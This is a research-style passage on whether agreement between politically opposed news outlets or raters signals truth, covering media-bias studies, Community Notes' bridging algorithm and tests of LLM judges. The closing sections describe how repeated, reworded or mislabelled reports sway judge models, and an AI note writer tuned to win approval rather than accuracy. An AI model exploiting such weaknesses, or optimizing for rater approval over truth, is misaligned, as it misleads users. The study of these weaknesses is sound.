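A language model can rate every article, while people can rate only a small sample. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compared models' ratings of 250 television news segments with people's ratings. Scores from three commercial models, including one from xAI and one from OpenAI, accounted for 82% to 84% of the variation in the human ratings. Scores from two open-weight models, which anyone can download, accounted for about 75%.

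Models agree less well on exact scores. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), the models rating encyclopedia articles gave identical scores only 24% of the time, though they were within one point of each other 88% of the time. *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) tested models on 12,000 political news articles and found that the closed commercial models called too many articles centrist. A program with this fault would miss some pairs of opposed outlets.

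Nakov and colleagues explain that developers often build large training datasets cheaply by giving every article its outlet's label. Many of those labels are wrong for the individual article, and a model could learn to recognise an outlet's house style instead of its slant.

Braghieri and colleagues avoided this by paying two people with graduate degrees to rate 3,759 articles without seeing where they came from. The raters scored each article from −3 (very left-wing) to 3 (very right-wing), considering its language, its political position and the issues it emphasised. In the 6% of cases where they disagreed about the direction of the slant, a research assistant gave a third opinion. The researchers used 3,033 of the articles to train Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 to do the same, and kept 726 to test it. They removed the outlet's name from each article so that the model couldn't use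 it as a clue.

On the test articles, the model's scores correlated at 0.76 with the raters' average. Both raters described themselves as weakly liberal, so the model might have learned their bias. But its scores also correlated at 0.83 with the ratings that Ad Fontes' politically balanced panels gave to 512 articles.

### How much does slant vary within an outlet?

Braghieri and colleagues then scored 1,054,124 articles on politics and public affairs, nearly all of those that about 100 of the most visited US outlets published online in 2019. They found that only 30% of the variation in slant was between outlets, while the other 70% was among articles from the same outlet.

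The 70% figure comes from the articles that people rated, not from the full million. Random errors in the ratings would have made outlets look more varied than they are, so the researchers used the differences between their two raters to estimate this noise and subtract it.

For example, the average New York Times and Fox News articles were 0.88 points apart, but at least half of each outlet's articles were neutral or leaned the other way. Scores across all the outlets had a standard deviation of 0.95. If 70% of the variance is within outlets and the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random Fox article would be to the left of a random Times article about one time in five.

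Some of this variation comes from mixing news with opinion. Opinion pieces made up 22% of the articles, and 43% of them scored at least 2 points from the centre, compared with 2% of the other articles. The variation among ordinary news reports, which matter most for the agreement rule, may therefore be smaller than the overall figure. But the outlet's label isn't necessarily more useful for these reports, since most are close to neutral whoever publishes them.

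Readers also don't see a random selection of an outlet's articles. On Facebook, the New York Post articles that conservatives clicked were on average 0.69 points to the right of those that liberals clicked. If a language model retrieves one article from each of two outlets, the two articles could be much closer together or further apart politically than the outlets' averages.

This makes an outlet's label a weak guide to whether an article is a report against interest. Suppose The New York Times publishes an article that damages a Democrat. If a news reporter wrote it, the editors may have demanded unusually strong evidence, but Bret Stephens, a conservative columnist at the paper, may have been glad to make the accusation. Scoring the text wouldn't distinguish these cases, because both articles might lean right. Researchers would also need to know who wrote the article and whom the claim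 hurts.

This uncertainty changes the result in the earlier example of the candidate who hid a donation. A report from a reluctant right-wing outlet had a likelihood ratio of 10, and a report from an eager outlet had a ratio of 2. Suppose the reader is only 80% sure that the right-wing outlet would be reluctant to run this story. The outlet would then report a true claim with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, and a false one with probability 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.13, so the ratio falls to about 4.5. If the left-wing outlet also reports the claim, the probability that the claim is true is 50% instead of 69%.

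### A second axis of opposition

Two outlets can also oppose each other on one subject and agree on another. In *Machine-Learning media bias*, D'Alonzo and Tegmark (2021) looked for such patterns in articles from about 100 news sources. Verity's two axes come from this analysis.

The researchers sorted the articles by topic, deleted direct quotations and counted how often each outlet used certain phrases. A program then placed every outlet and phrase on a map, with each outlet near the phrases it used unusually often. The program had no information about the outlets' politics, although the researchers chose the final list of phrases by hand.

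For articles about the Black Lives Matter movement, the main division was between left and right. The right-leaning site PJ Media used the word "riots" 0.97 times per article, compared with 0.02 times in The New York Times. Outlets' positions on this topic also had a correlation of 0.90 with their positions on abortion.

On military spending, however, the main split was along the second axis, between pro-establishment and establishment-critical outlets, and CNN appeared right beside Fox News. The table gives the average number of uses per article at four outlets. The Canary is a left-wing British site, and The American Conservative is a right-wing magazine that often opposes military intervention.

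| Phrase | The Canary | The American Conservative | Fox News | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "military industrial complex" | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "militarism" | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "defense spending" | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

Suppose CNN and Fox News both report a Pentagon claim that a new missile works. They oppose each other on abortion, but they may be equally willing to believe the Pentagon. Agreement between Fox News and The American Conservative might be better evidence that it does, even though both are on the right. The table can't prove this, since outlets that choose similar words don't necessarily make the same factual mistakes.

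The map also has some obvious errors, because the program counts phrases but ignores how they are used. It placed the socialist magazine Jacobin on the right because Jacobin often writes about "socialism", a word that right-leaning outlets use as a criticism. Breitbart appeared closer to the centre than Fox News, probably because it often mocked the slogan "defund the police". D'Alonzo and Tegmark call this problem "nutpicking", after the habit of quoting an opponent's most extreme statements.

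Choosing opponents further from the mainstream may also mean relying on worse journalism. Nakov and colleagues show that the outlets Media Bias/Fact Check rates as extreme left or right also get its lowest ratings for factual reporting. Reports from such outlets would have likelihood ratios closer to 1, so their agreement might add little evidence, however strongly they oppose the mainstream.

### Do opposed outlets cite different sources?

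Measures of slant don't show where outlets get their information, but a comparison of CNN and Fox News gives some indication. Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav (2025), in *You're Not Gonna Believe This*, analysed 476,000 articles published on the two outlets' websites from February 2020 to June 2022 and from September 2023 to June 2025. They matched articles with similar headlines from the same day to avoid just measuring which topics each outlet preferred. They checked 100 of the closest matches, and all covered the same event. A language model then marked each factual statement and the kind of source it cited.

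Even when the two outlets covered the same events, CNN cited experts, expert documents and officials more often than Fox News did. Fox News more often cited other news reports and direct evidence such as photographs, and more often quoted its sources word for word. CNN was also more likely to give a source for a factual statement and to name that source. The model made a fair number of mistakes, so small differences may not be reliable.

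This is mildly encouraging for the agreement rule, since outlets that consult different kinds of sources are less likely to repeat the same person's mistake. But the study counted types of sources, which doesn't show whether both outlets relied on the same source. The experts they cited most often were largely the same. And when Fox News cites another outlet's report, its article may add nothing to that report.

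One pair of articles in the study shows why researchers need to check each claim separately. In 2025, Fox News and CNN both reported that a second child with measles had died in Texas. Fox News cited the federal health department, while CNN cited The New York Times, which had obtained records of the case. Their agreement about the death was therefore based on at least partly different evidence. Both articles also said that Texas had 481 cases. Fox News took that figure from the state health department and CNN took it from state health departments' data, so the two articles provided little more evidence for the number of cases than one would have.

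### Left and right outside the United States

Most of these methods measure American politics. Groseclose and Milyo measure outlets against Congress, as do Gentzkow and Shapiro, and Media Bias/Fact Check's policy areas include voter identification and gun rights, which are not major disputes in many countries. The centre also depends on whose opinions define it. Groseclose and Milyo accept that someone who judged by world opinion might place nearly all of their 20 American outlets on the right.

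An American political label can also be irrelevant to a foreign dispute. An outlet's view of US taxes is little guide to whether it favours the government or the opposition in Cameroon, or whether it sides with Poland or Russia in an argument about a missile. For such claims, researchers would have to find out which outlets support each side. Even then, two outlets in the same country that disagree about everything else may rely on the same government for information and share a national interest in the claim.

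## Does agreement across political lines track accuracy, and which truths does it miss?

Sorting outlets by political side helps only if claims reported by both sides are true more often than claims reported by two outlets on the same side. No published study appears to have compared the error rates of these two groups. The nearest evidence comes from websites with politically mixed audiences, groups of lay people who judge the news, and Community Notes, the correction system on X. This evidence concerns agreement among readers or raters rather than outlets, and many people can approve of a claim that only one reporter has checked.

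### Websites that both sides read

*Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking* (Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues, 2022) combined the browsing records of 6,890 US residents with reliability scores for 3,765 news sources. The scores ranged from 0 to 100 and came from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists assess the standards of news sites. The residents had placed themselves on a seven-point scale from Democrat to Republican, so the researchers could calculate how much the politics of each site's visitors varied.

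Sites with more varied audiences had higher reliability scores. With the audience's average politics held constant, the correlation was 0.38 when each visitor counted once and 0.22 when each visit counted once, so audience variety accounted for about 14% and 5% of the remaining variation in reliability, respectively. These correlations are modest, but the correlation between a site's popularity and its reliability was only 0.03. Adding audience variety to a standard recommendation program led it to suggest more reliable sites, and it became only slightly worse at predicting which sites people would visit.

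Most of the effect came from sites with Republican audiences. Among these sites, a one-standard-deviation increase in variety was associated with a NewsGuard score about 13 points higher, compared with about 3 points among sites with Democratic audiences. When each visit counted once, the Democratic figure fell to 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The study gives the agreement rule little support and may count against it. If a program uses audiences to decide which outlets are opposed, it will treat outlets with one-sided audiences as the most opposed, and the least reliable sites were concentrated among these. One site that Democrats and Republicans both read may be a better source than two sites that each attract only one party. The study also can't show whether any particular claim was true, because NewsGuard scores a site's general practices.

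### Can a politically balanced group judge accuracy?

Other researchers have asked lay people to judge news stories and compared their answers with those of professional fact-checkers. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, cite a 2021 study by Jennifer Allen and colleagues in which a small, politically balanced crowd could match fact-checkers on contested political news. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, say a little more cautiously that this research shows such crowds can approach professionals' accuracy. Crowds may do worse on science. In another study that Andreou and Sirivianos cite, crowds' credibility ratings were closer to journalism experts' ratings than to science experts'.

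But a politically balanced group's average rating can be accurate even when its members disagree. Suppose a true headline embarrasses the Democrats. Republicans give it 6 out of 7 for accuracy and Democrats give it 4, so the average is 5. A false headline on the same subject gets 4 from Republicans and 2 from Democrats, an average of 3. Averaging cancels the parties' opposing biases, and the true headline still scores higher than the false one. A rule that required at least 5 from both parties would reject both headlines.

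The success of balanced crowds is therefore evidence for averaging opposed judgements, not for requiring opponents to agree. Averaging works only if the biases are roughly equal and opposite, so if both parties have read the same mistaken report, the average will be mistaken too.

### How Community Notes works

Community Notes requires agreement, and it has produced far more data than any experiment. It began as Birdwatch on Twitter (now X) in January 2021. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), anyone can become a contributor after six months on the platform if they have a verified phone number and a clean record. Contributors write *notes*, short texts that correct a post or add context, and rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.

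At first a majority of ratings decided whether a note was helpful. In March 2022 the company replaced this with a *bridging algorithm*, a ranking method that rewards content approved by people who usually disagree, as Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, explain. X doesn't ask raters about their politics. The algorithm works out who usually disagrees from the ratings alone, using this equation:

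predicted rating = *μ* + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤ* × *fₙ*

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The term *μ* is a baseline for all ratings, *iᵤ* is the rater's leniency, and *iₙ* is the note's general helpfulness. The last two terms place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, with zero in the middle. If both are on the same side of zero, the product of their positions is positive and the predicted rating goes up. If they are on opposite sides, the predicted rating goes down.

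A program searches for the values that best predict the real ratings while penalising large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each of the first three terms, but only 0.03 times the square of each position on the viewpoint scale. So when either general helpfulness or a shared viewpoint could explain a high rating, the program attributes most of it to the viewpoint.

For example, suppose the baseline is 0.4, and that equally lenient raters form two camps, at +1 and −1 on the scale. Three notes with ten ratings each would get roughly these values:

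| Ratings | General helpfulness | Size of viewpoint term |
|---|---|---|
| Five raters from each camp, all "helpful" | 0.6 | 0 |
| Five "helpful" from one camp, five "not helpful" from the other | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Ten "helpful" from one camp, none from the other | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The bottom two notes get the same values, although raters openly split on one and the other has only been rated by one side, which approved of it. The last note's ratings are 0.6 above the baseline, and the penalties divide this five to one, with 0.5 going to viewpoint and 0.1 to general helpfulness. The equation then predicts that a rater from the missing camp would give the note 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.

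X uses the general helpfulness score to decide whether to display a note, with a threshold of 0.4, according to Indicator's *Community fact checking on X survived Elon Musk*. Only the first note in the table would pass. Andreou and Sirivianos list further conditions: the viewpoint term must be between −0.5 and 0.5, the note needs a minimum surplus of helpful ratings, and filters take account of each rater's record and of specific faults raters have marked. X also runs versions of the model for particular topics and groups of raters, and in November 2025 it announced a pilot of a new way to combine scores. In practice a note needs about ten ratings before it can appear, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team.

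The scale seems to capture politics. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) reconstructed it from the public ratings. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other. In Japan and Brazil, the scale also partly reflected people's attitudes towards elites.

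### How accurate are the notes that X displays?

The best-known figure is from a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA*. Miller and colleagues report that 97% of the notes examined in that study, which covered COVID-19 and vaccines, were entirely accurate. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite other research in which displayed notes largely agreed with fact-checkers' verdicts. These results would be surprising if raters from both sides often approved of the same falsehoods.

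The accuracy rate of displayed notes doesn't show how much the agreement itself contributed, because that depends on how accurate the notes were before anyone rated them. Suppose 97% of displayed notes are accurate. If only half of all proposed notes were accurate, X would be about 32 times as likely to display an accurate note as an inaccurate one (a likelihood ratio of 32). If 90% were already accurate, the ratio would be only about 3.6. Researchers would have to check the notes that X withheld, as well as those it displayed, to find out which ratio is closer to the truth.

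The raters' judgments are also not independent, because they all read the same note and can click on the same link. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a link in 96.2% of the notes they analysed, and at least a quarter of the notes cited an established news outlet. If the linked article is wrong, raters on both sides can make the same mistake, just as opposed outlets can when they share a source.

The agreement is also not always stable. Chuai and colleagues studied 43,782 notes that X displayed between November 2022 and June 2024, and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared. This happened more often on posts about health or politics and on posts by influential users. Once a note appeared, it attracted many more ratings, with growing support from people whose views were similar to the author's and growing opposition from people with opposing views. A program that treated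 a displayed note as settled fact could reach a different conclusion a day later without any new evidence about the claim.

### Which notes never appear?

Most proposed notes never appear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings, everything X had released by March 2025. Of the notes that called a post misleading, X displayed 12%. Raters reached a consensus against another 3%, and the remaining 85% stayed unresolved.

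Notes about elections did worse than other notes from the same weeks:

| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, X displayed 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation. Few people of any party want to defend a fake cryptocurrency giveaway.

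Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that Community Notes "by design" moderates polarising content too little. This happens because, when raters divide along party lines, the equation attributes their ratings to viewpoint, and the note's general helpfulness stays low however good its evidence is. Notes reached helpful status on only 3% of Elon Musk's posts with proposed notes, and on fewer than 0.1% of such posts from Kamala Harris's campaign account.

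We can't tell from the low display rates how many accurate corrections X withheld, because some election notes are surely wrong and others are opinions. But in a simulation where the researchers knew which notes were helpful, the algorithm suppressed a substantial fraction of the helpful ones (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*).

The pattern still held in data from June 2026. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had displayed 27.2% of notes about scams, but 9.0% of those about COVID-19 and vaccines, 8.7% about climate, 7.4% about elections and 6.7% about immigration.

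Andreou and Sirivianos also found that raters divide along a second scale, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X displayed 71.5% of the least divisive on this second scale and only 11.7% of the most divisive. So X may not display a correction even when left and right barely disagree about it. The scale resembles Verity's distinction between pro-establishment and establishment-critical outlets, although Andreou and Sirivianos inferred its meaning from the notes' topics and didn't measure raters' trust directly.

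### The Los Angeles ballot update

A case from June 2026 shows how the filter can withhold a correction even when the facts are easy to check. Los Angeles held the first round of its mayoral election on 2 June. The next night, the Associated Press' automated feed loaded a new batch of votes in two parts. The first part contained about 24,000 votes for a group of candidates that included the incumbent, Karen Bass. The second part, which included the votes for Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative, arrived sixty seconds later. Across both parts, Pratt received 21,870 votes and Bass received 12,850.

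Somebody took a screenshot during that minute. Posts then claimed that Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes and treated this as proof of fraud. Renée DiResta, who researches online rumours, examined the response in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026). She found 60 notes on 29 posts, which together had about 25 million views. X displayed none of the notes. Fifty-one corrected the claim, citing sources such as the county's official results, and eight defended it.

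A tool that separates deadlocked notes from those with too few ratings classed nearly all of these as deadlocked. DiResta concludes that disagreement along party lines can block a basic fact-check. It is hard to believe that all 51 corrections were badly written, though some raters may have disliked a note's wording, and the public data doesn't show their reasons.

Officials on opposite sides did agree that the claim was false. The press office of California's Democratic governor called it a lie. Bill Essayli, the federal prosecutor in Los Angeles under President Trump, reviewed the county's records and said that every candidate had "received votes in every update". His statement resembles a report against interest, since it contradicted a story that Trump had shared. The correction would therefore have passed an agreement rule that compared officials, although it failed the one that compared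 raters.

The case also included a shared error. One of X's AI tools drafted a note saying that the results did show a batch with no additional votes for Pratt, citing NBC News and Wikipedia. News sites had briefly displayed incomplete figures from the Associated Press feed, so the tool had confirmed the screenshot without checking the claim about the votes. The note was later corrected, and the mistaken version never got enough approval to appear.

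### Do notes written by AI bridge the divide?

If political notes fail partly because people write them in a partisan way, more neutral writing should help. X has allowed AI accounts to propose notes since September 2025, though human raters still decide which ones appear. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by a US think tank, compared 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts with those that people wrote between September 2025 and March 2026:

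| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed, all topics | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Displayed, politics | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Judged helpful, among notes that reached a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |

When raters rejected AI notes, they were less likely to call them argumentative or speculative than when they rejected human notes. Their most common complaint was that the AI note wasn't needed. Some rejected notes were accurate but missed the point, such as one that explained where a meme character came from when the post was only a joke. A low helpfulness rating therefore doesn't always mean that the rater thought the note was false.

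The figures on politics suggest that style and sourcing account for part of the difficulty. But the AI accounts could choose which posts to correct, and may have chosen easier ones. Good writing is also not always enough, since the 13 notes that AI accounts wrote about the Los Angeles rumour failed along with the rest.

R Street measured whether raters approved of notes, not whether the notes were true. That difference matters more now that one AI system writes so many of them. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 X's Community Writer, which uses versions of Grok, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones. X's team trained parts of it on earlier ratings. It discards drafts that seem unlikely to win approval and deletes some notes after only three or four unfavourable ratings.

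Such a system could weaken approval as evidence. Suppose X displays 20% of accurate notes and 1% of inaccurate ones, a likelihood ratio of 20. If more persuasive writing raises these figures to 40% and 10%, X displays twice as many accurate notes, but the ratio falls to 4. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that this is happening. A writer that avoids notes likely to fail may also propose fewer corrections on the divisive topics where X already displays the fewest.

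### What does missing agreement show?

Even if agreement across political lines is evidence for a claim, a lack of agreement counts strongly against the claim only if agreement would have been likely had the claim been true. When true claims often fail to win agreement, a lack of agreement does not by itself make a claim doubtful.

A post says that mRNA vaccines change a person's DNA, and X doesn't display a contributor's note explaining that they don't. If contributors propose 1,000 notes about vaccines and 800 are accurate, X would display 90 of the 1,000 at the rate Andreou and Sirivianos found. If 97% of those 90 are accurate, X displays 87 accurate notes and withholds 713. About 78% of the withheld notes are then accurate, compared with 80% of all the notes. Learning that X withheld a note should therefore barely change a reader's confidence in it, and the biological evidence about mRNA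 should matter far more.

In the electoral example, the absence of a displayed note is very weak evidence that the Los Angeles rumour was true, or even that the correction was in doubt. *Fact-check?* (2026) studied posts that users had asked Grok to verify. Among 19,042 posts, 7.0% of those Grok judged inaccurate had a displayed note, compared with 1.6% of those it judged accurate, so 93.0% of the inaccurate posts and 98.4% of the accurate ones had none. If Grok's verdicts are right, the absence of a note has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06 in favour of the post being accurate, which should move a reader who began at 50% to 51%.

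A correction that X withholds can still be evidence that the post is inaccurate. Contributors had written notes flagging 25.4% of the inaccurate posts but only 10.0% of the accurate ones. Subtracting the posts with displayed notes leaves 18.4% of the inaccurate posts and 8.4% of the accurate ones with corrections that only people in the programme could see. A reader who thought a post 50% likely to be inaccurate, then learned that it had such a correction, should raise that estimate to about 69%. Doubting the correction because it lacked agreement would move the estimate in the wrong direction.

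People seem prone to a similar mistake. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2020 experiment in which Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines. People found the other headlines more accurate because they had no warning, which Pennycook and colleagues called the *implied truth effect*.

The same reasoning applies to outlets. In the earlier example of the right-wing candidate accused of hiding a donation, the right outlet would ignore the story half the time even if it were true. If the left outlet reports it and the right outlet is silent, the likelihood ratio is (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.45 × 0.95), or about 1.05. The silence nearly cancels the left outlet's report, so a reader who began at 10% stays at about 10%, and one who was already 99% sure from seeing the bank records should remain 99% sure.

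Silence can be strong evidence that something didn't happen if both outlets would normally report it. In the first example, the mayor's resignation, the ratio for silence from both outlets is (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.9), or about one twentieth. Silence about a scandal is weaker evidence because a partisan outlet may well ignore one on its own side.

### How a model could produce false balance

A language model that makes this mistake will tend to produce *false balance*, presenting two positions as similarly well supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Suppose a developer tells a model to state as fact only what both sides accept and to present everything else as a dispute. A user asks whether Pratt really received no votes in the update. The model finds posts that allege fraud and articles that deny it, so it writes that conservatives have raised concerns about the count while election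 officials say it was accurate.

Both halves of that answer could be true, but the answer would still mislead because it leaves out the county's figures, which are nearly conclusive. A user who takes the two halves to be equally credible might conclude that the rumour has a 50% chance of being true. Verity's practice of moving disputed claims into separate "narratives" carries the same risk if readers assume that each narrative is equally well supported.

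This also lets partisans remove a fact from the agreed list by continuing to deny it, even if they have no contrary evidence. The model would then be least willing to state the facts that one side has most reason to deny. For example, it might describe the fact that mRNA vaccines don't affect DNA as one opinion in a debate, even though disagreement on X doesn't change what mRNA does inside a cell.

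A model can avoid false balance and still acknowledge disagreement. If two outlets dispute how many people attended a rally and neither has a reliable count, a balanced answer is correct. The model has to compare the evidence behind each position to tell a dispute like this from one like the ballot update.

### Is it enough for the filter to be precise?

Defenders of Community Notes can reply that it was never meant to find every truth. A filter's *precision* is the share of what it passes that is accurate, and its *recall* is the share of all accurate items that it passes. In the vaccine example, precision was 97% but recall was only 11%, since X displayed 87 of the 800 accurate notes.

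There is a good case for accepting this trade-off for notes beneath posts. A displayed note reaches everyone who sees the post and looks like a verdict from the platform. If X often displayed partisan or mistaken notes, the users they targeted would stop trusting the system and might ignore accurate notes too. Withholding a good note leaves those users no worse informed than before. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe the filter's strictness as the platform's choice, and R Street says the algorithm is working as designed when it blocks notes with polarised support.

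The case for relying on agreement across political lines is weaker when no other method catches the truths it misses. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, warns that community notes may be too slow to serve as the main safeguard in crises and conflicts. DiResta, like Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, favours using notes alongside professional fact-checking, which doesn't need the approval of both sides.

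The omissions are also concentrated in politically contested subjects. A language model that accepted only claims that both sides approved would learn a great deal about scams and much less about elections, immigration and vaccines. No one has shown that precision is as high for political notes as the *JAMA* study found for vaccine notes. A strict filter is still useful if the model treats claims that fail it as unresolved rather than false. The model could then have checked the Los Angeles claim against the county's results.

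## Do language models count copies as confirmations?

A language model that searches for news will often find the same agency story at several outlets. If it treats each appearance as a separate confirmation, it can become far too confident in a claim, even if its developers have carefully sorted the outlets by political side. Researchers have tested for this mistake by writing the reports themselves, so that they know which ones share an origin. Several older models clearly make the mistake. Newer models vary, and the results depend heavily on how the prompt presents the reports.

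### One report against three reprints

Metales and colleagues, who also measured copying in real news, ran the most direct test. They used four *judge models*, language models that use the reports in their input to decide whether a claim is true. Two were small enough to run on a personal computer: a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and Microsoft's phi4, with 14 billion. The other two were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four are old by late-2026 standards.

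The researchers invented a set of people and decided which facts about them were true. They then wrote 80 false claims about these people, which the judges could assess only from the reports. The outlets were usually invented too. Each judge read a claim, with or without reports, and answered True or False. Without any report, no judge accepted more than 1% of the false claims. The table shows how many they accepted after reading different reports:

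| Reports shown to the judge | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical reports from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten identical reports from ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
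| Three identical reports, with a note that they have one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three identical reports from Reuters, AP and BBC News | 69% | 55% | 100% | 50% |

Two word-for-word reprints of a report add almost no evidence, so they should hardly change a careful judge's answers. But when Llama 3.2 received three copies of a report instead of one, 52 of its 80 answers changed from False to True, and none changed the other way. For phi4, 55 answers changed to True and none to False.

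The judges had no way to tell true claims about the invented people from false ones, so they accepted both at nearly the same rates. The experiment therefore measures how strongly the judges responded to reports, but it provides little evidence of how well they detect lies in general.

The percentages are also shares of claims accepted, not levels of confidence. If a judge accepts any claim it is more than 50% confident in, and its confidence in every claim rises from 45% after one report to 55% after three, its acceptance rate jumps from 0% to 100%. The rise from 6% to 71% therefore shows that copies influenced Llama 3.2, but not how much they changed its confidence in a typical claim.

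Forcing a True or False answer can also hide the effect of copies. Under the forced choice, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers let it answer Unsure, it accepted 11% of the claims after one report and 59% after three copies. The copies did persuade it, but the forced choice hid most of the effect by making it accept many claims after a single report. With the Unsure option, phi4 went from 33% to 96%.

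Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, accepted 93% of the false claims after one report, so further copies could do little to raise that rate. A system that used it as a judge would need to correct the model's trust in single sources before addressing how it counts multiple ones.

The judges were less likely to accept false claims about familiar subjects. For false claims that contradicted well-known facts, three copies raised acceptance from 7% to 24% for phi4, from 6% to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 6% to 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The starting figures are for a claim with no report at all, so the increases include the effect of seeing any report as well as the effect of copying. The judges resisted legitimate updates to known facts about as much as they resisted false claims, so a judge's prior knowledge can also make it reject real news.

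### Different outlets, famous names and different wording

Llama 3.2 responded only to the names of the outlets. It accepted none of the false claims when all three copies came from one outlet, and 71% when the same text appeared under three names. phi4 responded to both repetition and the variety of names. It accepted 21% after one report, 62% after three copies from one outlet and 90% after three copies from different outlets.

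Shared news agency text would make models more likely to count copies as confirmations. When OANN and Mother Jones both used text from Reuters, a model judge like Llama 3.2 could have treated the two names as a reason to believe the text without detecting that the sentences matched.

Both phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer claims when the researchers attributed three identical reports to Reuters, AP and BBC News. Acceptance fell from 90% to 55% for phi4 and from 76% to 50% for Gemini. Metales and colleagues suggest that identical text from three rival organisations may look suspicious. This explanation fits the results better than the alternative, that coverage of someone unknown by three such large organisations seemed implausible. When the same three names appeared on differently worded reports, phi4 accepted 95% of the claims and Gemini 97%.

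Different wording is poor evidence that outlets did their own reporting. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim that appeared in three different wordings, although nothing in the prompt showed that the outlets had gathered the information separately. A model that discounts identical text but fully trusts rewordings would still be easy to mislead.

Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. This drop probably doesn't reflect the reasoning of the reader in the mayor example, who comes to suspect that every outlet is reprinting one story. If it did, an explicit note that the reports were reprints should also have lowered acceptance, but adding one to three copies had no significant effect. Some of phi4's answers also ran past the length limit, and the researchers counted them as rejections. Without these answers, phi4 accepted 61% of the claims after ten copies,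 which is still well below 90%.

### Does it help to tell the judge about the copying?

In some trials, the prompt stated that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and should count as one source. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had treated the three copies as one report, it would have accepted about 64% of the false claims. It accepted none of them, and none of the true claims about invented people either, so it was treating the note as a warning against the claim.

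The forced choice makes this look worse than it was. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer Unsure, it did so for every claim that came with the note. Unsure is a defensible answer to a single unverified source, although the model accepted 11% of the claims when it saw one report without a note.

A false note that three copies were independent did not significantly raise any judge's acceptance. But when a note described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. Someone could exploit this to suppress a true story by labelling separate reports as copies.

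A plain table listing each report's outlet and original source worked about as well as the note for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which then accepted 1% of the false claims. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 the table worked better than the note, reducing acceptance to 49% and 42%. Neither worked for phi4. In every case the researchers supplied the correct source, whereas a real system would first have to work out where each report came from.

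### Repetition during training

Copies might also affect a model through repetition in its training data. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which each false claim had one origin and ten copies, and trained a small model on it. When trained on every report, the model absorbed 86% of the false claims about invented people. When trained on only the first report of each claim, it still absorbed 83%, and the difference was not statistically significant. For this model, whether it was trained on a claim at all mattered much more than the number of copies.

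This may not hold for larger training runs. Metales and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Churina and colleagues in which a model changed its answers about many more facts as the share of false statements in its further training rose. That study did not compare copies with independent reports.

### More sources or just more text?

In the experiments so far, adding a copy usually meant adding both another outlet and another block of text. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) separated the two in *Whose Facts Win?*, which tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

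Each test showed a model two tables about a fictional subject, such as a person, place or product. The tables differed in one detail, such as a woman's nationality, and the model had to choose which version was correct. The researchers attributed the tables to fictional government agencies, newspapers, social media users or named individuals. They used 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first.

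A model might prefer one answer even without knowing the sources, perhaps because a particular nationality is more common. Schuster and colleagues therefore measured how much the sources changed its choice:

source preference = P(answer A, with sources) − P(answer A, without sources)

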